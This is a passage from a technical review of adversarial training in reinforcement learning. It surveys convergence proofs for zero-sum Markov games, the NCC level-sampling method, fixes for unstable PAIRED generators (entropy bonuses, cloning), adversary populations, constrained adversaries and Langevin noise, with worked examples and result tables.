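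Quick and colleagues then tested every controller against every adversary from the same scheme. In the arms race, the controller from the sixth round could no longer cope with ordinary random errors, and the one from the ninth could no longer work with accurate sensors. The adversaries also lost skills in both schemes that trained in rounds, where later adversaries did less harm to a fixed expert controller than the first one did. When the controller and adversary learned at the same time, training did level off, but with the adversary dominating. They think that probably none of the three schemes would ever converge.

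The arms race nevertheless produced the best controller, although it kept no old opponents. In its worst case, the controller from the seventh round generated 8 per cent more power than turbines that just face the wind, while the other controllers in the comparison generated 32 and 39 per cent less in their worst cases. The test covered only five wind conditions, so the size of the margin is uncertain. The controller from the last round was not the best, so Quick and colleagues found the best one only because they had saved and tested a controller from every round.

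## Which update rules are proved to converge?

Training produces a sequence of policies, and convergence proofs differ in which of these policies they cover. A last-iterate guarantee covers the policy at the end of training. An average guarantee bounds the mean error over the whole run, so a policy picked from the run at random is good in expectation. A best-iterate guarantee means only that at least one policy in the run was good, without identifying which one.

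In linear systems and finite games, several methods provably reach the policy with the best worst-case performance. For neural networks, the usual guarantee is only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the policy there may still be poor.

### Solving the adversary before every step

The linear system in which alternating training diverged also has a method that provably works. Zhang, Hu and Başar use two nested loops:

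1. Hold the agent's controller $K_n$ fixed and train the adversary, starting from no disturbance, until it reaches its best response $L(K_n)$.
2. Hold that adversary fixed and take a single small step for the agent.
3. Return to the first step with the new controller.

The agent's step is

$$K_{n+1} = K_n - \eta\,\nabla_K C\big(K_n, L(K_n)\big)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $C$ is the total cost and $\Sigma$ is the expected sum of the squared state over time (a matrix if the state has several components). Dividing by $\Sigma$ makes this a natural policy gradient, whose step doesn't grow merely because the state wanders far from zero.

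The proof assumes that the first controller is robustly stable and that $\eta$ stays below a bound that depends on that controller. Every later controller is then robustly stable too, so the adversary always has a best response. The cost isn't convex in $K$ or concave in $L$, but under standard assumptions every point with zero gradient is an equilibrium, so the agent can't get stuck elsewhere. The controller converges to the equilibrium at a rate of $1/N$ in the number of agent steps $N$. The inner loop converges at a linear rate, so its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step.

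The one-number system shows why the agent takes only one step at a time. Long training against the frozen adversary from $K = -6.6$ and $L = -2.56$ destabilised the system. From the same starting point, a single step with the largest permitted $\eta$, about 0.018, takes $K$ to −5.78. The adversary then re-solves its problem and switches to $L = 0.40$, so the agent can no longer exploit the old disturbance. The next two steps take $K$ to −5.66 and −5.59, close to the equilibrium at −5.50. The worst-case cost from $x = 1$ falls from 54.1 to 35.0 after one step and 34.3 after two, compared with 34.0 at the equilibrium.

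A designer still has to find a robustly stable controller to start from. Zhang, Hu and Başar suggest taking any stable controller and using gradient steps to reduce its amplification of disturbances below 1. In their example, doing this from $K = -4.6$ produced a robustly stable controller, from which even alternating single updates converged. They have no proof that this method always works.

The convergence proof also assumes exact gradients and a fully solved inner loop. It covers only linear systems, but the equilibrium controller also tolerates nonlinear disturbances. This makes the restriction slightly less severe, because an engineer can treat the error from approximating a nonlinear robot with a linear model as part of the disturbance.

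### A fast adversary and a slow agent

Solving the adversary's problem before every agent step takes a lot of computation. Updating both sides in every episode, with a much higher learning rate for the adversary, approximates this with less computation. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this method converges in zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions, provided the game has some chance of ending at every step.

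Each side sees the state, its own actions and its own rewards, but not the other side's actions. Its policy is a table of probabilities, mixed with a little random exploration. After each episode, both sides take a policy gradient step and project the result back onto valid probabilities. For a target error $\varepsilon$, the agent's learning rate is of order $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the adversary's is of order $\varepsilon^{6}$. If $\phi_i$ is the agent's policy in episode $i$, the theorem states that

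$$\max_\phi \min_\theta J(\phi,\theta) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_\theta J(\phi_i,\theta)\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

after a number of episodes $N$ that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. This averages the errors of the policies, not the policies themselves, so it avoids the problem that an averaged policy can do worse than its parts.

The theorem's learning rates are far from those used in practice. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the agent's learning rate is about $3\times10^{-11}$ and the adversary's is about 32,000 times larger. Daskalakis and colleagues didn't try to optimise the exponents of $\varepsilon$ in these rates and expect that others can improve them.

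The guarantee covers only the slow side, because it acts as the leader while the fast side stays close to a best response. A designer who wants the guarantee for the environment rather than the agent can make the environment the slow side. The slow and fast roles also have to be coordinated in advance.

The proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that, with the opponent held fixed, a policy far from optimal always has a substantial slope towards a better one. In the two-route game with $p = q = 0.999$, the slope with respect to the probability $p$ is $1-2q$, or about −1, so an agent that adjusts $p$ directly quickly learns to turn right. The slope of −0.001 given earlier was with respect to $w$, the weight inside the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-w})$, so an agent that adjusts $w$ instead is slow to leave the same bad policy.

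In longer games, the strength of this property depends on how often episodes start in the states a best response would visit most. If they rarely start there, the slope can be small and the bound on training time grows.

The theorem also assumes that both sides see the whole state, so it does not cover an agent that sees only the part of a maze in front of it. It guarantees nothing about the last policy in the run. Daskalakis and colleagues tried equal learning rates for both sides with the extragradient method, which takes a trial step and then updates using the gradient found there. The method converged in their small experiments, but they showed that the usual condition for proving convergence fails even in a game with one state.

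### Rewarding randomness

Rewarding random behaviour can make the last iterate converge. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give each side a bonus proportional to the entropy of its policy. Entropy is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero for a fixed choice and highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus damps rotation, as the quadratic penalty did in the $xy$ game. With a fixed bonus weight $\tau$, alternating gradient steps converge at a linear rate if the starting point satisfies a condition, which a large enough $\tau$ guarantees.

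However, these rules converge to the equilibrium of a different game. Suppose an agent chooses once between actions worth 1 and 0. With the bonus, its best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's value. It picks the better action 88 per cent of the time at $\tau = 0.5$ and almost always at $\tau = 0.1$. A larger $\tau$ speeds up training but moves the solution further from the one the designer wants.

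Zeng and colleagues therefore reduce $\tau$ during training, in proportion to $k^{-1/3}$ at step $k$. The agent's learning rate falls as $k^{-2/3}$ while the adversary's stays constant, so the agent is again the slower side. The last iterate then converges to the equilibrium of the original game with an error of order $k^{-1/3}$, and the guarantee now covers both the agent and the adversary. Making the error ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many steps. Zeng and colleagues estimate that with the learning rates of Daskalakis and colleagues, the error shrinks more slowly than $k^{-1/10.5}$, so the same improvement would take more than 30 billion times as many steps.

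These results require exact gradients and a positive chance of starting in every state. More unusually, they also require that the equilibrium with the bonus gives every action at least some fixed probability, however small $\tau$ becomes. Many games violate this, since good play often means never taking certain actions. Zeng and colleagues think the assumption is an artefact of their proof, and the method also converged in a test game that violates it.

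The tests used games with two states and two actions per side. In a game whose equilibrium requires randomness, the regularised policies oscillated at first, then converged smoothly after about 10,000 of 50,000 steps. Without the bonus, the last iterate never converged, although the average of the policies slowly did.

### Two results from October 2026

The methods so far treat the two sides differently, although the order of moves doesn't affect the value of a finite Markov game. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) treats both sides alike. Each iteration first calculates the value of every pair of actions under the two current policies. It then treats each state as a small matrix game with those values as payoffs, adds an entropy or similar bonus, and gives both sides their equilibrium strategies in that game. Without the bonus, this procedure can cycle.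 Li proved that if the bonus shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, the last iterate converges to the equilibrium at a linear rate.

With two actions per side, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, Li's bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after about 25,000 iterations. Each further tenfold reduction in error takes about 4,100 more. But every iteration requires exact values and an exact solution to a matrix game in every state. Li notes that one could estimate the values from samples instead, but solving the matrix games may then take more computation than collecting the data. Extending the method to continuous states remains open.

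*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yuheng Zhang, 2026) studies the opposite case, where neither learner knows the rules of the game. The two learners play one continuous game and see only the states, their own actions and their own rewards. The method again rewards randomness, but the bonus weight falls more slowly when the value estimates lag behind. It also separates estimating the value of each state from setting the values the policies train on, which earlier methods combined. A fast-moving average produces the estimates. The training values change only in small steps, and only after the game has visited every state again, so each learner's target moves slowly enough for it to follow.

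The error of the current policies falls as $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ moves, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound holds with high probability throughout the run. The best earlier result of this kind had a rate slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about ten thousand times as many moves, rather than more than a billion times as many. Neither side has to learn more slowly than the other. If the opponent's policy converges to a non-equilibrium policy, the learner approaches a best response to it.

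The main restriction is that play must reach every state from every other within a bounded average time, whatever the two policies are. The plain maze from the first section breaks this rule, because an agent that starts in the north-west corner and always steps north never leaves that corner.

### Why these proofs don't carry over to neural networks

Tables of probabilities are practical only for small games. A neural network usually turns its outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, a version of the sigmoid for several actions. Gradients then become tiny when a good action has a probability near zero. Cen and Chi describe how serious this can be even for a single agent in a fixed environment with a table of softmax weights. The plain policy gradient always converges to the optimal policy in the end. But for some problems, the number of steps needed to bring the error below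 0.15 is at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c/(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $c$ is a constant. The natural policy gradient avoids this. Its bound is of order $1/((1-\gamma)^2 T)$ after $T$ steps and doesn't depend on the number of states at all, if the gradients are exact.

*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) assumes gradient dominance for a network instead of proving it. The adversary controls part of the differential equation that governs the system's motion. The method uses a double loop like the one for linear systems and allows general forms of policy. With exact gradients, the last iterate converges at a linear rate. With sampled gradients, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. In experiments that used a neural network for the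 dynamics, robust methods designed for discrete time steps did poorly, and the continuous-time versions did clearly better.

These rates require gradient dominance for both the agent and the adversary, smooth dynamics, and an adversary whose own training converges. Gradient dominance is a strong assumption, and *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* gives counterexamples to a closely related property in robust Markov decision processes.

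A third approach simplifies only the adversary's problem. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves convergence for objectives that are concave in the adversary's parameters but need not be convex in the agent's. Before each agent step, an inner loop of gradient ascent brings the adversary close to its best response. The agent's worst-case objective then has a gradient that changes smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent on it reaches a point where that gradient is small.

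### NCC: an adversary made of probabilities

Monette and colleagues brought this idea to the design of levels with a method called NCC, short for nonconvex-concave. They replace PAIRED's neural generator with a list of $N$ levels and a vector $y$, which gives the probability of training on each one. Let $s_i(\phi)$ be the score of level $i$, for example the agent's regret there. The objective is

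$$\min_\phi \max_y\; y^\top s(\phi) + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\log y_i .$$

The first term is the average score of the training levels. It is linear in $y$, so without the second term the adversary would put all its weight on the level with the highest score. If two levels had nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the agent could move all the weight from one to the other.

The entropy term prevents these jumps. The second derivative of $\alpha H$ with respect to $y_i$ is $-\alpha/y_i$. Since $y_i$ is at most 1, this is always $-\alpha$ or lower. The objective therefore curves downwards at least as sharply as the parabola $-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}y_i^2$ in every direction, a property called strong concavity. A strongly concave function has exactly one maximum, and here it is at

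$$y_i \propto e^{s_i/\alpha} .$$

With two levels and $\alpha = 0.5$, if the scores change from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.51 and 0.49, the first level's weight only moves from 0.49 to 0.51. Without entropy, the weight would jump from 0 to 1. With entropy, the adversary's best response is unique, so the ties that caused problems in the two-route game don't occur, and by Danskin's theorem the agent's worst-case objective has an ordinary gradient.

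In each round, the agent takes a small gradient step on levels drawn from $y$, and the adversary takes a larger step up its own gradient, $s_i + \alpha(-1-\log y_i)$. The new weights generally don't add up to 1, so the adversary projects them onto the nearest valid probabilities. If no weight would become negative, this means subtracting the same amount from each. Here is one update with three levels, $\alpha = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.4:

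| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret $s_i$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Old weight $y_i$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Entropy slope $-1-\log y_i$ | −0.307 | 0.204 | 0.609 |
| Total slope | 0.547 | 0.302 | 0.305 |
| Weight after the step | 0.719 | 0.421 | 0.322 |
| Weight after projection | 0.565 | 0.267 | 0.168 |

The weights after the step add up to 1.461, so the projection subtracts 0.154 from each. Level A gains weight because of its high regret. Level C has zero regret but loses little weight, because the entropy term favours rarely used levels. If the regrets stayed the same, further updates would bring the weights to about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. Without the entropy term, four steps of this size would put all the weight on level A.

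The theorem applies when the score is the regret or the negative return, which keep the game zero-sum. It assumes a fixed list of levels, bounded rewards and episodes of limited length. The agent's network must be smooth, which bounded weights and smooth activation functions ensure, and must give every action some minimum probability. Every level must also keep a minimum weight $\xi$. Let $\ell$ be a bound on how quickly the gradient of the objective can change. If the adversary's learning rate is of order $1/\ell$, the agent's is of order $\alpha^2/\ell^3$ and each update uses enough episodes, then at least one policy in the run satisfies

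$$\big\|\nabla_\phi \max_y \big[y^\top s(\phi)+\alpha H(y)\big]\big\| < \varepsilon$$

within a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{\Delta\,\ell^3}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\ell^3}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^4},$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far the first policy is from the best one. Halving $\varepsilon$ can therefore take up to sixteen times as many rounds.

Unlike the guarantees for PAIRED, NCC's theorem covers the training process, and it allows the agent to be a neural network. Its guarantee is much weaker than the results for finite games, since it shows only that some policy in the run has a small gradient. It also applies only to the levels on the list. If none of them has long walls, the theorem gives no guarantee about how the agent handles long walls.

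The learning rates in the theory are also far from those used in practice. The paper's formula for $\ell$ includes the term $\alpha/\xi$. With 4,000 levels, $\xi$ can't exceed 1/4,000, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ the bound $\ell$ is at least 200. Ignoring constants, the adversary would then have to learn at least 16 million times faster than the agent. In the Minigrid experiments, the nominal learning rates differed by a factor of at most 100.

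### How far the experiments follow the theorem

Monette and colleagues compared NCC with random levels, replay of high-scoring levels and Sampling for Learnability in three environments, with ten training runs per method. NCC beat the earlier methods in two of the three environments.

In Minigrid, the agents had to solve new mazes with 60 walls. NCC had the highest average success rate, but the methods' learning curves overlapped a lot. The clearest evidence for NCC in Minigrid is its lead on each agent's worst solvable mazes, described earlier. In XLand-Minigrid, NCC with the learnability score solved considerably more tasks than the other methods. Each run took about three and a half hours, compared with more than nine for Sampling for Learnability.

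In the third environment, a complex survival game called Craftax, NCC did better than level replay but only about as well as a version of Sampling for Learnability that used the same generalised score. Both methods favour levels of intermediate difficulty, and Monette and colleagues think this explains the similar results. Learning the probabilities by gradient seems to have added little in that game.

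The algorithm in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem in several ways:

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| List of levels | Fixed | Fixed in Craftax; elsewhere, new levels replace low-scoring ones |
| Agent's update | One plain policy gradient step | PPO, with several updates on the same data in some environments |
| Optimiser | Fixed learning rates | Adaptive learning rates |
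| Level score | Regret or negative return | Also learnability and an estimate of regret |
| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | Constant and above zero | At most 0.05 in Minigrid, shrinking in Craftax, zero in XLand-Minigrid |

Monette and colleagues made these changes because following the theorem's assumptions gave worse results. The Minigrid runs with regret come closest to meeting those assumptions, since they keep the game zero-sum and the entropy weight positive. NCC improved most on earlier methods in XLand-Minigrid, but the proof can't explain that success, because the learnability score means the game isn't zero-sum and $\alpha = 0$ means the objective isn't strongly concave.

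## What has stabilised trained adversaries in practice?

NCC got its convergence proof by replacing PAIRED's neural generator with a list of levels. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) kept the generator and studied why it trains badly. In mazes, the generator stopped exploring and produced increasingly empty levels. In a car-racing game, the agent fell so far behind the antagonist that it never caught up.

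### A generator that stops exploring

The maze generator places each wall in one of 169 cells and gets no reward until both agents have played the finished maze. During training its choices became nearly deterministic, which Mediratta's team call entropy collapse. The mazes lost most of their walls, so the agents had little chance to learn to navigate and did poorly in the test mazes.

Such a collapse is hard to reverse because the generator learns only from levels it produces. If it puts a wall in some part of the grid in one level out of a thousand, it needs about a thousand levels to get a single sample of how that wall affects regret, and by then the agents have changed.

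The remedy is to add a bonus for randomness to the objectives of the generator and both agents. PAIRED's default settings gave this bonus a weight of zero. Mediratta and colleagues used weights between 0.01 and 0.1 for the generator, and half of that or less for the agents. NCC's entropy term works on the same principle.

### An agent that falls behind

In the racing game CarRacing, the generator places 12 points that define a closed track. It soon found tracks where the antagonist did well and the protagonist did badly. After about two million steps the tracks became simpler, and the generator kept producing round loops. Only the antagonist could drive these, so regret stayed high and training didn't push the generator towards other tracks. After five million steps the protagonist still couldn't drive a round track, although the antagonist had learned to with the same algorithm on the same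 tracks.

PAIRED relies on the agent learning whatever easy level it currently fails. If the agent can't learn it, the curriculum stops there. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the problem as collusion, because the generator should set a fair test for both agents but is rewarded for helping the antagonist.

Since the antagonist can already drive the track, the protagonist can copy it. Mediratta's team added a cloning term to the protagonist's loss:

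$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_A(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_P(\cdot|s)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_P$ are the policies of the antagonist and protagonist, $\kappa$ is a weight, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose the antagonist steers left at a bend with probability 0.9 and right otherwise. The divergence is 1.76 if the protagonist steers left with probability 0.1, and 0.04 if it steers left with probability 0.8. In two-way cloning, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

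### How much the changes helped

The first two columns of results give the average share of 12 test mazes that the agents solved, over five training runs. The last column gives the average return on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, over ten runs.

| Method | Mazes, trained with 25 walls | Mazes, trained with 0–60 walls | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.21 | 26 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.52 | 498 |
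| One-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.49 | 129 |
| Two-way cloning | 0.18 | 0.11 | 220 |
| One-way cloning and bonus | 0.59 | 0.47 | 386 |
| Two-way cloning and bonus | 0.39 | 0.45 | 641 |
| Level curation | 0.64 | 0.61 | 531 |

The curation methods keep high-regret levels instead of training a generator, and one of them, ACCEL, also edits the levels it keeps. The table shows Robust PLR for the 25-wall mazes and CarRacing, and ACCEL for the other mazes.

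The entropy bonus was the only single change that clearly helped in all three settings. Cloning helped most in CarRacing, where the protagonist had fallen behind. Two-way cloning combined with the bonus beat Robust PLR there by 21 per cent. In the 25-wall mazes, the two agents already earned similar returns, so they had less to learn from each other. Cloning also narrows the gap between the agents, which the generator's reward measures. That may explain why two-way cloning did badly in the mazes, though the experiments didn't test this.

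One-way cloning with the bonus scored close to Robust PLR in the 25-wall mazes (0.59 against 0.64), and with five runs each, the difference could be due to chance. However, Mediratta's team tuned the new versions on three of the 12 test mazes but left PAIRED at its default settings in that comparison. They also tuned the CarRacing versions on three of the 20 test tracks.

They also replaced the neural generator with an evolutionary one, which leaves no neural generator to stabilise. It edits levels at random and keeps those where the antagonist most outperforms the protagonist. In the 0–60-wall setting, the protagonist solved 50% of the mazes with this generator alone and 79% when one-way cloning was added, compared with 75% for ACCEL, over ten runs each. The 4-point difference from ACCEL means little, because ACCEL scored only 61% in the earlier five-run comparison.

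Neither the bonus nor cloning solves the locked-door problem, where both agents lack the same skill. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested PAIRED in mazes where some goals require a key. The generator was unlikely to build levels that required the key, so the protagonist got little practice with keys and did extremely poorly on test levels that needed them. In ordinary mazes, training with PAIRED worked about as well as training on random levels and worse than training with DEGen, the paper's own generator, which builds each level as the agent plays.

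### Training against several adversaries

An agent trained against an adversary that pushes at every step can also fail by learning to beat only that adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the adversary's wind always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall when the wind stops or changes direction.

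Suppose the wind pushes with force $w$, the robot counters with a fixed force $c$, and its loss is $(c+w)^2$. Against a constant wind of $w = 1$, the best choice is $c = -1$, with a loss of 0. That policy loses 1 in calm air and 4 if the wind turns to $w = -1$. If the wind in each episode is either 1 or -1 with equal probability, the average loss is $c^2 + 1$ and the best choice is $c = 0$, which never loses more than 1 in any of these conditions.

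A single adversary can't easily provide this mixture. Its policy usually adds normally distributed noise to one preferred action, and independent gusts roughly cancel out over an episode. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained several adversaries from different random starting weights. They drew one at random for each episode and updated each adversary only on its own episodes. If the agent specialises against one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness.

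One test for overfitting was to exchange adversaries between training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers. Agents trained with three adversaries were generally robust to the exchange.

Each adversary added a disturbance to the agent's actions, up to a quarter of the agent's own maximum. The next table gives the return on robots with altered friction, averaged over ten training runs.

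| Task | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one raised the return by 75 per cent on Hopper, 7 per cent on HalfCheetah and 2 per cent on Ant. On Hopper, performance declined as the number of adversaries rose beyond about three. The total training data was fixed, so each adversary in a larger population had less of it, but Vinitsky's team didn't show that this caused the decline.

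Random training did better than the populations on Hopper and Ant, but it had an advantage because its ranges included the friction values used in the tests. On HalfCheetah it did much worse, because the policy became good at low friction at the expense of all other conditions. With a different friction range, random training was the most robust method on HalfCheetah too.

Vinitsky's team don't know why populations of adversaries help. Several adversaries may approximate the random mixture that the equilibrium requires, or may just make it more likely that one of them is strong. More opponents aren't always better. In the wind-turbine experiment by Quick and colleagues, controllers trained against all earlier adversaries did worse than the best controller from the arms race. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later adapted populations as a baseline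 for teams of cooperating agents, a different problem from the original robot tasks.

### Rewarding the adversary for solvable tasks

An adversary can also make the task so hard that the agent learns nothing. Huang and colleagues address this by rewarding the adversary for what a well-trained agent could achieve. The adversary maximises

$$-\alpha\, J(\phi,\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, V^*(\theta),$$

where $V^*(\theta)$ is the best possible return in environment $\theta$. A second agent, the oracle, trains in each new environment to estimate it. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the minimax adversary, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it is half the regret.

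In the easy, hard and impossible levels used earlier to compare minimax and regret, the agent earns 1, 0.2 and 0, and the best possible returns are 1, 0.9 and 0. The adversary's scores are therefore $1-2\alpha$, $0.9-1.1\alpha$ and 0. It chooses the hard level when $\alpha$ is between about 0.11 and 0.82, the easy level when $\alpha$ is lower, and the impossible level when $\alpha$ is higher.

Huang's team also added a term to the agent's gradient for the adversary's reaction, because the agent leads their Stackelberg game. This term can matter when $\alpha$ is below 1 and the two objectives are no longer exact opposites. Calculating it requires second derivatives for every pair of the adversary's parameters. With 10,000 parameters, that is 100 million numbers, so the method requires a lot of computation for large networks.

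In one test, the agent had to merge onto a motorway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car accelerated. A minimax adversary made three updates for every agent update. After about 20 iterations it learned to block the lane, and the agent's reward stayed at its minimum for the rest of training. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the new update, the agent learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane, away from the other car.

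The second test was a lunar-landing game in which the adversary delayed the agent's actions. The new method did better than the alternatives at delays of zero to three steps. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for $\alpha$ worked well, but 0.6 made the agent too cautious. The range of workable values was much narrower than in the three-level example. Automatic tuning of $\alpha$ did about as well as the best fixed values. With $\alpha$ held at 0.5, the Stackelberg update gave more stable training than ordinary alternating updates, so the gain didn't come from the new objective alone. Each result comes from five training runs, and both tasks are small.

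### Limiting the adversary's strength

Designers can also restrict the adversary directly. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier methods that penalise large disturbances, keep the dynamics close to their previous values, or match the adversary's strength to the agent's progress. Its own method guarantees that part of the return remains achievable. If an action could lead to a return of 10 without interference and 2 under the worst attack, a setting of one half requires the adversary to leave a return of at least 6 achievable, halfway between the two.

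Curriculum adversarial training (CAT) starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it on a schedule. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) varies how well the adversary chooses its actions instead of how hard it can push. Its method, QARL, starts by giving the adversary an entropy bonus with a large weight, which makes its pushes nearly random. QARL then lowers the weight as the agent improves, until the adversary is fully adversarial.

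RACER builds on QARL by restraining the adversary when the agent is already in a risky state. It adds a risk term $R(s)$ to the agent's reward before reversing the sign, so the adversary receives $-(r + R(s))$. For a walking robot, the risk rises as the torso drops below a chosen height or the speed falls too low. The adversary therefore loses reward by keeping the robot on the ground, where the robot learns little. On a walking task, weakening attacks in risky states gave higher returns than ignoring the risk, while strengthening attacks in those states badly destabilised training.

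Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, took their limit from H-infinity control. They constrain the agent and the adversary through a function $F$ that acts like stored energy:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\lambda^2\,|w| - |r|\big).$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance and $r$ is the signal whose response to $w$ the designer wants to limit. If $F$ ends an episode at its starting value, summing over the steps shows that the total of $|r|$ is at most $\lambda^2$ times the total of $|w|$. A neural network learns $F$, and both sides incur a penalty for violating the inequality.

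The theory only loosely matches the algorithm. In control theory $r$ is normally an error, but Zhai's team use the reward as $r$. Their theorem also requires $F$ never to be negative, but they train it to match advantage estimates, which are often negative. The stability guarantee therefore doesn't cover the trained networks.

The method still did well in simulation. Zhai and colleagues tested controllers on robots with 100 combinations of body masses and counted the combinations where the controller failed less than 2 per cent of the time. On Hopper, the average count was 38 for the constrained method, 20 for RARL and 15 for training without an adversary. On three other tasks, the constrained method beat RARL by only about four or five combinations. When they raised the adversary's maximum force on two pendulum tasks, RARL's controllers got worse quickly beyond a certain point, while the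 constrained method's controllers tolerated stronger adversaries. This supports the idea that the constraint keeps a strong adversary from ruining training.

They also flew a real quadcopter through racing gates with a 99-gram load, using a controller trained in simulation. The controller tracked pitch and roll more accurately than a conventional one, but yaw less accurately. The flight test didn't include RARL, so it doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

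### Adding noise to the weights

Gradient training can also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, show this with the payoff

$$x^2y^2 - xy,$$

which the agent maximises by choosing $x$ and the adversary minimises by choosing $y$. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but both slopes are also zero wherever $xy = 1/2$. At $x = 1$ and $y = 1/2$, for example, the payoff is −0.25. This is the worst possible result for the agent against that $y$, and it would gain by moving in either direction. It stays there because its gradient is zero.

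Random noise can move it away. Langevin training adds noise to every weight update:

$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \eta\,\nabla_\phi J + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is standard normal noise and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. The adversary's update has the same noise but the opposite gradient sign. In the toy game, Kamalaruban's team proved that ordinary gradient dynamics get stuck if they start with $xy$ above 1/2, while noisy updates move towards the equilibrium on average.

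The full method also averages the weights over several noisy steps. On eight MuJoCo tasks with five seeds each, agents trained this way coped with altered masses and friction better than agents trained without the weight noise. The method also succeeded on InvertedPendulum, where the method of Tessler and colleagues had failed. But Kamalaruban and colleagues searched 24 combinations of noise settings for their method and only six for each alternative. In another experiment, the agent did about as well when they removed the adversary and kept the noise. Much of the gain may therefore come from the noise making any agent more robust, rather than from a better solution to the game.

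### Direct comparisons

The remedies address different failures, and most of the evidence comes from the teams that proposed them.

| Failure | Remedy | Comparison by another team |
|---|---|---|
| Generator stops exploring | Entropy bonus | None in the studies above |
| Agent falls behind the antagonist | Cloning | None in the studies above |
| Agent overfits to one opponent | Population of adversaries | Baseline for teams of agents |
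| Adversary makes the task too hard | Stackelberg regularisation | None in the studies above |
| Adversary makes the task too hard | Schedule or dissipation constraint | Four robot tasks, schedules only |
| Training stops at a poor point | Langevin noise | Four robot tasks |

Reddi and colleagues compared QARL with Langevin noise and CAT and reported that QARL outperformed both. They left the dissipation constraint out of the comparison because they thought it required more knowledge of the system.

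*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* compared all three again in 2026, along with RARL and RACER. The table gives average scores against the newly trained adversaries, with standard deviations over five seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 498 ± 1 |
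| Langevin noise | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498 ± 1 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 499 ± 0.3 |

Langevin noise and CAT scored below plain RARL on all four tasks, with a clear gap on Cartpole-Balance. QARL was roughly level with RARL. The Langevin noise test isn't an exact replication, because the original experiments used a different learning algorithm and an adversary that interfered with the agent's actions, but it suggests the earlier gains don't automatically carry over to a new setting.

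RACER had the highest average everywhere, but its 37-point lead over RARL on Hopper-Stand is small compared with a standard deviation of 191. Besides the risk term, RACER has a penalty that limits disagreement between its two critics. Agents normally rely on the lower of the two predictions, so a large disagreement makes them too pessimistic. In a separate test on altered robots, penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 improved the average score on all four tasks, but a weight of 0.001 lowered it on all four. Nothing in the method explains this pattern, and with five seeds it may be chance.

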